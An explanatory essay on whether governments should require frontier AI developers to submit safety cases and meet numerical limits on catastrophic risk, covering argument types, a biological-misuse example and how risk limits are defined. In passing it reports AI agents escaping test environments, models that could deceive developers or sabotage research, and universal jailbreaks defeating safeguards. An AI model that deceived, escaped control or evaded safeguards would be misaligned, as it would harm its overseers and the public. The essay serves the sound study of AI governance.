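# Requiring AI Developers to Submit Safety Cases, and Numerical Limits on Catastrophic Risk

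## What a safety case is and why governments might require one

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Companies write safety cases for nuclear power stations, railways, aircraft and self-driving cars, usually before a decision that would be hard to reverse. In some industries, a regulator must approve the safety case before the company may build or operate the system. Since 2024, researchers have proposed that governments require safety cases from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Under some of these proposals, the developer would have to show that the probability of a catastrophe is below a fixed limit, such as 0.1%.

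Much of the AI literature takes its definition of a safety case from the British Ministry of Defence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes this definition, which requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" and to hold for a particular application in a particular operating environment.

Suppose, for example, that an installer wants to open a lift in an office block. The installer claims that the lift can carry up to eight people without seriously hurting any of them. To support this, the installer first lists the ways a lift can hurt people. The car can fall, the doors can open onto an empty shaft, or the car can move off while someone is stepping out. The installer then argues that the car would fall only if every cable snapped and the emergency brake also failed, because any single cable can hold a full car. The evidence is the load test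 on the cables, the drop test on the brake and the record of who checked them. The safety case applies only to carrying up to eight people in this shaft, with an inspection every six months. It doesn't cover other uses, such as moving a grand piano.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, call the same parts objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. They also require the main claim to be about an outcome, so "the lift meets the industry standard" or "we ran the usual tests" does not qualify. They require the reader to assume the system is unsafe unless the argument convincingly shows otherwise.

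### What a safety case is not

The AI document most similar to a safety case is the safety framework, a developer's company-wide policy for finding and reducing severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists typical contents: a schedule of tests during training and before and after deployment, and conditions under which the company would halt development. In May OpenAI (2026) published a framework that explains how its practices line up with Californian and European rules. A framework covers all of a company's frontier models, while a safety case concerns one system in one setting. Buhl and colleagues also note that a developer can follow its framework fully without showing that its model is safe, if the framework sets its limits in the wrong place. In a safety case, the developer must also defend the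 framework by explaining why a model that stays under those limits is safe enough to release.

A system card is the description a developer publishes alongside a model, including the tests the model was given and its scores. Buhl and colleagues think system cards arguably already contain a safety argument, which is that the model is too weak to do serious damage. But the reader mostly has to supply the reasoning. If a model scores low on a virology test, for example, someone still has to explain why it could not help a person build a weapon.

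An audit is a check by an outsider. The auditor may examine a safety case, or a company's accounts, or its locks, but does not write the argument. A licence is the state's permission. British nuclear regulation keeps these apart clearly. The Institute for Government describes the nuclear site licence as a legally binding document with 36 conditions attached, and guidance from the Office for Nuclear Regulation explains that one of those conditions obliges the operator to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. So the operator argues, the regulator assesses, and the licence makes the arguing compulsory. (The regulator uses the term more loosely than AI researchers do. For the Office for Nuclear Regulation, "safety case" covers the whole body of documentation that shows high standards of nuclear safety, or any part of it that the operator submits.)

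### Goals and rules

In the example above, the installer chose the emergency brake. Whether the state should make such choices instead is an old dispute in safety regulation. *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Bishop, Penny and colleagues, 2001) illustrates it with a cliff. Prescriptive regulation would require a one-metre rail along the edge, while goal-based regulation would require the landowner to prevent people from falling over but let the landowner choose how.

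Bishop and colleagues, who include two officials of the UK Civil Aviation Authority, identify three problems with prescriptive rules, such as one requiring a landowner to install a rail. If someone climbs over the rail and dies, the landowner has complied with the law, so the blame falls on whoever wrote the rule. Rules are also based on past experience, so they fit new designs poorly and are occasionally dangerous when applied to them. Finally, a rule reflects the best practice of the time it was written, and may eventually stop a company from adopting something better. Two British inquiries, the Robens report of 1972 and Lord Cullen's 1990 report on an offshore oil disaster, pushed regulators towards setting goals instead, for similar reasons.

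Compliance is harder to check when a rule leaves the means open. An inspector can see a rail, but a landowner who prevents falls by a less obvious method has to explain how it works. A safety case provides this kind of explanation. Bishop and colleagues describe the aviation authority's draft rule for air traffic software, whose goal was to bring risks down to a tolerable level and then as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP, the British duty to keep reducing a risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth). A supplier with perfectly safe software would still have failed the rule if it could not produce arguments and evidence. The draft graded the required evidence in five levels according to the danger, and at the higher levels it called for a second, independent argument in case the first had missed something.

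Buhl and colleagues list several advantages of prescriptive rules. Rules are short and public, so outsiders can check whether a regulator is enforcing them. They treat companies alike and often cost less to comply with. A safety case may run to hundreds of pages, parts of it secret, and an official must judge whether to accept it, which leaves room for favouritism and for officials who learn everything they know from the industry. No one has shown empirically which approach prevents more accidents. Rae and McDermid (2012), in *Goal-Based Safety Standards*, looked for evidence favouring one and drew no definitive conclusion. *Goals-based and rules-based approaches to regulation*, a study on the UK government's website, found little systematic comparison of the two and noted that most regimes mix them.

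The preference for goals over specific rules in AI therefore rests on reasoning about the industry. Buhl and colleagues list five conditions that favor safety cases over specific rules: experts cannot say which measures work, rules are slow to change, companies know far more than the regulator, the stakes are high, and the companies are few and rich. They judge that frontier AI probably meets most of these conditions. They would still write rules for the better-understood risks, and would turn the best current safety cases into fixed rules for ordinary future models. Feakins and colleagues object to a similar suggestion to turn safety cases into standards, because the point of safety cases was their flexibility. The two positions are compatible if the fixed rules apply only to models that are no longer new.

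### How the idea reached AI

Safety cases formally became part of British nuclear regulation in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, and other industries adopted them over the following decades. AI researchers took up the idea in earnest in 2024.

By March 2024, researchers and legislators were already asking AI developers for proof of safety, but in vague terms. A bill then before the Californian legislature, for example, called for a "positive safety determination" without much detail on how to reach one. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), published that month, aimed to fill this gap. It sorts the possible arguments into four families: the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it from causing one, it can be trusted not to cause one, or other trustworthy AI systems judge it safe. The paper defines a safety case as showing that the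 probability of a catastrophe during a set period of deployment is below an acceptable threshold, for example 0.1%.

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil et al., 2024) proposes that governments choose categories of risk and set a threshold for each, and that developers be required to show they stay below it. Its illustrative thresholds range from 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power to 1 in 100,000 for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons. The paper cites nuclear plants and infant cribs as precedents for putting the burden of proof on the maker.

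In October 2024, Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI suggested, more cautiously, that early safety cases could omit numbers and begin as a filing requirement that gave the regulator no power to block anything. The UK's AI Security Institute had by then set up a research programme on safety cases, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote them into their safety frameworks.

Some safety engineers consider AI safety cases a poor copy of those in older industries. In those industries, Feakins and colleagues argue, engineers begin the safety case at the design stage and revise it until the system goes out of service. AI safety cases mostly start when the model is finished, and amount to a report that testers found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and its test results are only one part of the argument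 that it is safe. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that merely confirms a decision already made.

At least one developer has since moved in this direction. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* took the nonbinding position that companies should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI treats that as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that anyone can yet make one as rigorous as those in aviation.

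### Why put the burden of proof on developers

The argument for a legal duty starts with developers knowing the most about their own models. They have most of the specialists and see results months before anyone else, and Buhl and colleagues suspect that some of their knowledge is hard to write down even when a law demands it. Legal powers to obtain this knowledge therefore have limits. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers and run its own evaluations. Yet *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the Commission's AI Office still works partly with the companies' own definitions and cannot see decisions such as what counts as "safe" or when to stop testing. Lena proposes a public taxonomy of these choices. A safety case would also reveal many of them, because the developer would have to defend them as steps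 in an argument.

But because developers know the most about their models, they are also best placed to leave things out. Clymer and colleagues cite the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who complains that safety arguments often omit important dangers and that reviewers fail to notice. They propose a "risk case", in which paid outsiders argue that the model is dangerous and a regulator hears both sides. Feakins and colleagues reply that British defence authorities considered and rejected risk cases. Even so, omissions remain a concern, as they do in any document that a company writes about its own product.

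Governments might also require safety cases because competition may discourage companies from doing them thoroughly by choice. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow the acceleration of AI on its own. The signatories know this pressure at first hand, but their statement documents no case in which it led a company to skip a test, and they asked for international tools to pace development, not for safety cases. If they are right, companies will tend to cut back voluntary safety cases that threaten a release date, and requiring safety cases from every competitor would keep careful companies from being put at a disadvantage.

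The same pressure between countries discourages any one of them from imposing a mandate. In December 2026 the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for compulsory independent testing of frontier models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Most such models come from the United States and China, and he feared that Britain could lose access to them if it imposed its own rules. His objection would also apply to compulsory safety cases, though it is strongest for a country that imports its AI and much weaker for the United States.

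A catastrophe would also harm people outside the company that caused it. Buhl and colleagues use "catastrophic" for harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so if a disaster is large enough, other people bear some of the losses, whatever a court decides. Smaller incidents have already affected outsiders. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British members of parliament, notes that AI agents have broken out of test environments and accessed government systems.

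Developers' superior knowledge, competition and harm to outsiders together make a good argument for an outside check and for getting the evidence from the developer. A duty to hand over test results might satisfy both, though the usual conclusion is that those who create a risk should have to show that it is acceptable. British safety law has a related principle, which the Health and Safety Executive's *Innovation in regulation* states as "those who create risks are best placed to control them", but being best placed to control a risk is not quite the same as having to prove that it is acceptable.

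When the evidence about a model's safety is inconclusive, the model is held back if the developer has the burden of proof and released if the government has it. The case for placing the burden on the developer rests on the view that releasing a dangerous model is a worse mistake than holding back a safe one. That is easy to accept for a harm that kills tens of thousands of people, but much less obvious for damage that a lawsuit could remedy.

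For AI, the evidence may well be inconclusive. Buhl and colleagues found reasonable methods only for arguing that a model is too weak to be dangerous, and they expected that argument to stop working as models improve. They wrote that the science needed to make a safety case for stronger models did not yet exist. A strict mandate could then act as a ban on some models until that science is developed. They accept this outcome and say that a sufficiently advanced system should stay undeployed until someone can make the case for it. People who expect large benefits from such systems, or who expect a foreign rival to release one anyway, will see this effective ban as the main reason to oppose the mandate.

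A good safety case used to be decent evidence that the people who wrote it understood their system, because nobody could write one otherwise. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that this no longer holds when companies work in a hurry and AI writes much of the paperwork. They would require the person who signs off a release to show separately that they can explain the argument, use it to make predictions and say where it might fail.

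### Two separate demands

Proposals for AI often fail to distinguish a duty to submit a safety case from a duty to meet a numerical limit on risk. The British committee treated the two separately. It found ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety, and listed the lack of defined risk thresholds and the lack of safety evidence before release as separate gaps. It also held that decisions about acceptable risk belong to the government, which is accountable to parliament.

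A government can require a safety case without setting a numerical limit. The filing requirement that Buhl and colleagues describe would work this way, as does the common test for self-driving cars, which is that the car be at least as safe as a human driver. A government can also set a limit without requiring a safety case. Clymer and colleagues give the example of an aircraft navigation system, which must place the aircraft within a circle of ten nautical miles' radius at a specified reliability. Engineers can measure that directly, but nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe in the same way, so a numerical limit on it would in practice need a supporting argument. Wasil and colleagues ask for both a safety case and a numerical limit, which is harder than either alone because the developer has to attach a probability to the safety case's conclusion and defend it.

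## What a regulator could require the document to contain

A regulator that asked for safety cases without describing them would receive a different kind of document from each company. It could start by requiring the four parts that Buhl and colleagues list: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Academic papers, templates by the UK's AI Security Institute and companies' risk reports contain more detailed suggestions. None of these documents has the force of law.

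### The system and its permitted uses

The developer first has to say exactly what it wants to do. Buhl and colleagues ask it to describe the model's architecture, training and safeguards, and how people will get access to the model. Their sample entry describes a network with a trillion parameters, open to anyone with a free online account, with an AI assistant that flags suspected rule-breaking to a member of staff. The type of access matters because if the developer instead published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone could run a copy without the flagging.

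Clymer and colleagues would have a safety case cover everything the system needs to run safely: all the running copies of the model, the software around them, and the contractors who review flagged conversations. If the argument relies on those contractors, the developer should presumably state in the document how many there are and how quickly they work.

The permitted uses should include internal use, because developers are often the first heavy users of their own models. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) explains that the company deployed Claude Opus 4.6 internally before releasing it, and also covers models that only its staff can use. The August edition disclosed an internal model that Anthropic has no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A duty that began at public release would never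 apply to that model, even though someone could steal it or it could sabotage the company's research.

### Harms, routes and the top claim

The document then has to specify which harms it covers and how large they must be. Clymer and colleagues count thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage as a catastrophe. Anthropic reserves the term for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. An attack that killed 5,000 people would meet Clymer and colleagues' definition but probably not Anthropic's. A regulator that let companies choose their own definitions therefore could not compare their filings.

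For each harm, the developer lists the routes by which the model could contribute to it. Anthropic's section on sabotage by AI models has eight, including poisoning the training data of future models and distorting decisions inside major governments, plus a heading for "other pathways". No such list can be complete, but a regulator could at least require the developer to say how it searched for routes and who outside the company checked the list, as Buhl and colleagues do in their sample.

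The top claim is what the rest of the document must prove. It may include a probability. In Buhl and colleagues' sample, a system is acceptable only if its chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is below one in ten million per year. They would let early safety cases omit numbers. The top claim in those cases could instead be that the model stays below a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers extra safeguards.

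The regulator also has to decide what to compare the risk with. Anthropic reports both the risk its models add to the risk from other companies' models, and the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. Suppose five companies sell equally dangerous models. Each can truthfully claim that its model adds almost no risk, since an attacker could use one of the other four. If the regulator accepted that claim from all five, it would approve a danger that none of them had to justify. It therefore makes sense to require both figures, or at least a comparison with a world without any such models.

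### The main kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues explain their types of argument by asking how someone could show that a robber will not steal a diamond. The robber might be a baby who can't walk yet, or might be in jail, or might be firmly committed to obeying the law. (Their fourth family, relying on the word of other AI systems, is meant for much more advanced models.)

In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause the harm even with every restriction removed. A red team, a group hired to attack the system, first works out how a person or the model itself might cause the harm. It then designs safe substitute tasks that anyone able to carry out those plans could also do. The developer trains the model on examples of these tasks, to bring out any hidden ability, and shows that it still fails. Finally, the developer argues that the model won't learn to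 do the tasks while in use and that the red team hasn't missed a much better plan. Because the red team always misses something, the model should fail by a wide margin, for example by failing much easier versions of the tasks.

Clymer and colleagues think this argument can be very convincing for weak models. Like Buhl and colleagues, they expect it to fail for strong ones, because a model able to do half of all intellectual work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. In 2024, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues observed in *Safety case template for frontier AI* that developers still relied largely on inability arguments.

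The jail corresponds to a control argument, in which the model could cause the harm but safeguards prevent it. Safeguards against human misuse include filters and account bans. To guard against the model's own misbehaviour, developers can limit what it has access to and check what it does. For this argument, the red team attacks the model with its safeguards in place. The argument also requires the developer to protect the weights from theft, since a thief could run the model without safeguards.

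In a trustworthiness argument, the developer shows that the model behaves as intended in a wide range of tests and argues that it will continue to do so in use. The second claim is hard to justify because millions of users will put the model in situations that no tester thought of. Clymer and colleagues expect that justifying it for advanced systems will take fundamental research.

### Evidence, assumptions and confidence

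The evidence may include tests, mathematical models, expert surveys and records of company procedures. Buhl and colleagues would have reviewers check some of it themselves, for instance by rerunning selected tests. The document also needs to explain how the evidence supports its conclusion. In its February report, Anthropic concluded that the risk from AI automating research and development was very low. The evaluator METR, which also saw unpublished material, judged in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

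Assumptions are claims the argument relies on but does not prove. One example from Clymer and colleagues is that companies allowed to fine-tune a model (train it further for their own purposes) will follow the terms of service. A regulator could ask who checks each assumption and how often.

The developer should also say how confident it is in each claim. Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to quantify confidence in an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. They found this difficult, although the attempt can improve the safety case. They also propose a way to decide which possible flaws to investigate first. For a reviewer with a few weeks to read several hundred pages, a list of the claims the developer is least confident in may be more useful than a percentage.

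### An example: biological attacks

Suppose a developer wants to release an assistant that is good at biology. The top claim of the developer's safety case is that the release will not materially raise the risk of a biological attack.

An inability argument would be the simplest, but it has become hard to make. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) tested novices on computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts using the internet on three of the four tests for which expert scores were available.

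Solving problems on a computer is still very different from doing the work in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial closer to what is needed for an inability argument. The researchers randomly assigned novices to use either language models or only the internet, and had them attempt five laboratory tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. A developer could cite such a trial, but only for models about as capable as those it tested. By the time researchers publish the results, the developer will probably have a newer model.

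The developer will therefore probably argue from safeguards. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote out such an argument with staff of the AI Security Institute. It follows a five-step template from the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*: state what the safeguards must prevent, list them, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and justify why all this is enough. The imaginary developer trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, checks users' identities, filters questions and answers, bans suspicious accounts and pays people who report ways around the safeguards. In simplified form, the argument rests on these claims:

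| Claim | Evidence offered | How the claim could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The model adds to the risk only by helping novices along one known route | Experts' reading of ability tests | Skilled people also benefit, or another route exists |
| The test requests resemble what an attacker would ask | Expert judgement | The experts leave out something an attacker needs |
| Testers are better than novices at getting past the safeguards | The developer hires skilled testers and pays them well for success | A large public finds a weakness that a small team missed |
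| The calculation overstates the added risk, if anything | Expert judgement of its assumptions and inputs | The inputs are wrong |
| The developer will correct a growing risk within a month | Company policy | The developer notices too late |
| The safeguards stay in place | Company policy, and no outsider seems able to remove them | The company itself leaves them off |

The calculation in the fourth row turns the testers' results into an estimate of risk. The testers record how long it takes them to get answers to a set of harmful requests despite the safeguards. The developer then estimates the yearly harm from novices as

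$$R = a\,D\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

Here $a$ is the number of attempts per year and $D$ is the expected damage from a successful one. The function $f(t)$ describes how long people keep trying before they give up, and $p(t)$ is the chance of success for someone who spends time $t$. The developer calculates $R$ for a world without the assistant and again for a world with the protected assistant. The difference is the risk the release adds.

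In this model, safeguards work by slowing the attacker down. Suppose a novice using an unprotected assistant would reach a certain chance of success after 20 days, and getting past the safeguards takes another 60. The novice would then need 80 days to reach the same chance, and most people will have given up by then.

The formula makes some strong assumptions. It uses the same number of attempts with and without the assistant, so it leaves out people who try only because the assistant makes the project look feasible. It also assumes the assistant affects risk only by saving time. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but think a developer can choose the inputs cautiously enough to compensate. They call the result a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

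The claim in the last row of the table has already proved false at one company. Anthropic first deployed models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but The Next Web reported that until April 2026 the filters did not run on 133 million chats with contractors. According to a summary on the investor site Webull, Anthropic fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere. A written policy is therefore poor evidence that safeguards stay on. The regulator can fairly easily fix this by asking for automatic records of which conversations went through the filters.

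The first row is the weakest, because every other row depends on it and only expert opinion supports it. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases of possible biological misuse, and the people involved were researchers, according to FOX Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. An experienced biologist may need only a few answers from the model, and Clymer and colleagues say that their method works badly when a small number of requests can do great harm. If skilled users are the main danger, an estimate based on novices leaves out most of the risk. A regulator should therefore require a separate argument about skilled users, even if it has to be much less precise.

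### The critique from safety engineers

In a critique presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Feakins and colleagues object to the habit of starting a safety case only once the model is finished. They also object to claims that rest directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough, such as the claim in the cyberattack template by Goemans and colleagues that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. Feakins and colleagues think it is a mistake to write separate cases for separate stages, such as one for the initial training, because decisions at one stage affect the others. AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in aviation and nuclear power, but Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification fails if the researchers adopt none of the methods those industries use.

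In the older industries, engineers start with a list of hazards and try to eliminate each one. Where they can't, they make it less likely or less severe. A named "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining, or residual, risk or to spend more on reducing it. A hazard log records the action taken on each hazard.

Feakins and colleagues apply this approach to AI in a worked case study. The top claim in their diagram is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact in a given setting. Below this claim are two hazards, a model that deceives its developers and a model that gives out material useful for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each hazard, the developer must show sufficient controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. In the weapons branch, the developer filters dangerous material out of the training data, trains the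 model not to reveal any that it still learns, checks users' identities and monitors the model's answers after release.

In the biological example above, Clymer and colleagues assume the model has dangerous knowledge and ask whether the safeguards around it are good enough. Feakins and colleagues would also ask why the model learned the dangerous biology, which data the developer considered leaving out, and who decided to keep it. They would apply ALARP to the safeguards as well.

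A defender could answer that the critics are comparing early sketches with finished practice. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the AI Security Institute admit that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for frontier AI. They publish sketches partly to find out what is missing. In the 2024 paper, Buhl and colleagues also told developers to start the safety case during development, keep records and update the case after release, although Feakins and colleagues are right that the paper discusses this only briefly.

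A defender could also say that AI differs from aircraft engines because an engineer can calculate how thick a turbine blade must be before anyone makes one, whereas AI developers often discover what a model can do only by testing it. The safety argument for AI then has to rely more on testing. Feakins and colleagues partly concede this, since they expect many quantitative methods from older industries to work poorly for AI.

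Every result in their case study is a placeholder, such as an "X%" fall in harmful answers compared with earlier models, and the diagram does not specify how large X must be for the controls to be sufficient. ALARP may not provide a threshold either. If the possible harm is extreme enough, almost no safeguard costs grossly more than it is worth, so the developer never reaches a point where it may stop adding safeguards.

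Still, their demand for records of decisions made during development seems right. Developers already make these decisions, so recording them would take little extra work, and a regulator would struggle to reconstruct them a year later from the finished model.

### When the developer must redo the case

Suppose a regulator accepts the biological safety case for a chat assistant in January. By June, without training a new model, the developer has updated its filters many times, let business customers fine-tune the existing model, and connected it to a web browser and to software that operates laboratory equipment. Does the January case still hold?

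Buhl and colleagues want the original safety case to list which changes it covers and which require an update. Their sample case includes a buffer for expected improvements. Under it, the developer must write a new case once better prompts and surrounding software have produced the gains expected over a year, or once further training exceeds 10% of the computation used in the original training.

The filter updates are not a problem, because the safety case already covers them. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer updates its filters every 24 hours and keeps testing them. Fine-tuning by customers is harder to handle, because it would use a tiny fraction of the original computation and so would not trigger the 10% rule. Yet it might weaken the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, which the argument relies on. Either the red team must attack fine-tuned versions too,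 or the document must exclude them.

Connecting the model to laboratory equipment requires no training, so a rule based on computation would not cover it. But it undermines the claim that the model can add to the risk only by advising novices. The developer has to go back to the list of routes and redo everything that depends on that list.

A sensible rule would be based on how each change affects the argument. The developer would reopen every claim whose evidence the change has made out of date, and every claim that depends on one of those. It could make small changes and log them, but it would need approval before making any change that affected the list of routes, the permitted users or the safeguards' basic design. The regulator would have to spell out this distinction in its guidance, since a developer in a hurry will tend to think its changes are small.

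A safety case can also become invalid when the developer has changed nothing, for example if someone publishes a universal jailbreak, a simple trick that gets past the safeguards for any question. Clymer and colleagues give the developer one month to respond. In their simulation, which uses illustrative inputs, the risk crosses the limit three months after such a jailbreak appears, so responding within a month is fast enough, but it would be far too slow for an attack that takes only a few days to prepare. The month also starts only when the developer notices the rising risk, and Anthropic's filters were off for its contractors for eleven months. In their 2024 paper, Clymer and colleagues propose that approval expire after a fixed period, and that outside auditors monitor the system continuously and revoke approval earlier if new evidence invalidates the case.

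Periodic reports alone would leave long gaps. Anthropic, for example, plans to publish a risk report every three to six months. The August 2026 report covered events up to 15 July. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while.

All of these rules rely on a model staying the same between updates. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that a test result normally remains valid until the next update, because deployed models do not learn from their users. If a model did learn in use, its test results could become outdated at any time. Clymer and colleagues imagine a model that cannot help make a biological weapon when it is released, but works out the missing steps after hundreds of conversations with biology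 professors. The developer of such a model would have to keep testing its abilities while people used it, or forecast how much it could learn and show that it would still be far from dangerous when the approval ran out.

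## What "a 1% risk of catastrophe" means

Suppose a law barred developers from releasing any AI model with more than a 1% risk of catastrophe. Nobody could comply with it until it also specified how much harm counts as a catastrophe, how far ahead the developer has to look, and whether the 1% applies to each model, to everything one company does or to the whole industry. It would also have to define what the risk should be compared with and whose estimate settles the matter.

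A complete version might read: "A panel appointed by the regulator judges that there is a less than 1% probability that this model, within a year of its release, will contribute to an incident killing more than 1,000 people who would have lived if no company had released a model this capable." Changing any one part of that sentence can change the permitted danger by a factor of a hundred.

### How much harm

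California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calls the three states' definitions nearly identical.

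Under the Californian definition, an accident that seriously injured 51 people and killed no one would count as a catastrophe, but a thousand separate attacks that killed ten people each would not, because no single attack would kill or seriously injure more than 50. The harm must also arise in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, it commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or it evades the control of its developer or user. A deadly cyberattack in which a hacker closely supervised the model would probably fall outside the definition.

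California legislators have already lowered the threshold for a catastrophe once, from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries in an earlier draft of SB 53 to 50 in a later one, according to analyses by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026, found that all current American state bills set the threshold between 50 and 100 deaths, or at $1 billion in damage. The European Union's definition is broader and includes disrupted infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm.

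Companies have used much higher figures. The first version of Anthropic's safety framework gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024) complains in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* that nobody has rigorously justified such figures, and that a developer could lobby for a higher death threshold to put its own model in a lower risk class.

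Many writers on AI risk use "catastrophe" to mean human extinction, which is far larger still. A 1% chance of an event that kills 50 people means 0.5 expected deaths, while a 1% chance of extinction means about 80 million, not counting anyone who would have been born later. Two people who agree that a 1% risk of catastrophe is acceptable could therefore be accepting expected death tolls that differ by a factor of more than 100 million.

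A limit on the risk of a smaller harm is too loose for a larger one. If a law allows a 1% chance of an incident that kills more than 50 people, it also allows a 1% chance of extinction, since extinction would kill more than 50 people. A regulator worried about both would need a separate, much lower limit for extinction.

### Over what period, and for how many models

A constant risk of 1% a year compounds to about 10% over ten years and 63% over a century. A developer's promise to keep the risk below 1% therefore means little unless it specifies the period covered.

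The period a risk estimate covers is harder to define for an AI model than for a reactor, which can't melt down once its operator has shut it down and removed the fuel. Someone might learn a dangerous technique from a model and use it two years later, after the developer has withdrawn the model. The law would have to specify whether the period covers the use of the model or the harm that follows. If the developer publishes the weights, or a thief copies them, people can keep using the model indefinitely, so a one-year estimate leaves out most of the time in which it could do damage.

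The next choice is the unit. Suppose the limit applies to each release. If every release carries a probability $p$ of catastrophe and the releases are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe in $n$ releases is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 1%, the total risk is about 18% over 20 releases and about 63% over 100. Several companies that each release a few models a year would reach 100 releases fairly quickly. To keep the total risk from 100 releases within 1%, a regulator would have to limit each one to about 0.01%. A 1% limit for the whole industry is therefore about a hundred times stricter than a 1% limit for each model, though a newspaper might describe both the same way.

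The formula assumes that the risks from different releases are independent, but they are correlated because successive models from one company share training methods, filters and staff, and companies copy each other. In the extreme case, all the risk comes from one shared cause. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the standard way of training models to behave well has a hidden flaw. If the flaw exists, any model trained that way would cause a catastrophe, and nothing else can go wrong. Then the total risk is 1% whether companies release one model or a hundred.

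The risks from different models are presumably partly shared and partly independent. If about half of each model's 1% risk comes from a shared cause and the other half is independent, the total chance of a catastrophe is about 10% over 20 releases and about 40% over 100. Correlation therefore lowers the total chance, but it can also make a catastrophe worse, because many models fail in the same way at once.

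A regulator that doesn't know how strongly the failures are correlated can add the individual risks together to get an upper bound on the total probability. But this works only if each developer has counted the harms that its model could cause in combination with others. Kasirzadeh points out that several models could each stay below a limit and exceed it together, for example if an attacker uses one model for the steps that another refuses to help with. If every developer tests its model alone, none of their estimates will include that attack.

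Setting the limit per company instead would stop a developer from adding another 1% risk with every release, and it would cover models that the company only uses internally. But the total risk could still grow with the number of companies. For this reason, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* that per-company limits don't really make sense. He would prefer something like a cap-and-trade system, in which the whole industry shares one fixed risk budget forever. A company acting alone could imitate this by guessing its share of the industry and limiting itself to that share of the budget.

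With a budget of 1%, a company that makes up a fifth of the industry would get 0.2%. It isn't obvious how to define a company's share, though, because a company with a fifth of the revenue might own the only dangerous model. In a trading system, that company could buy allowances from the others, but the regulator would first need to measure how much risk each company was using, which is much harder than measuring a power station's carbon emissions.

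### Compared with what

Suppose a developer has a new model that carries a 1% risk of catastrophe. Like the companies in the previous section, it excuses the model by pointing to other developers. It expects a rival to release an equally capable model next month, so it concludes that its own model *adds* almost no risk and therefore complies with the limit.

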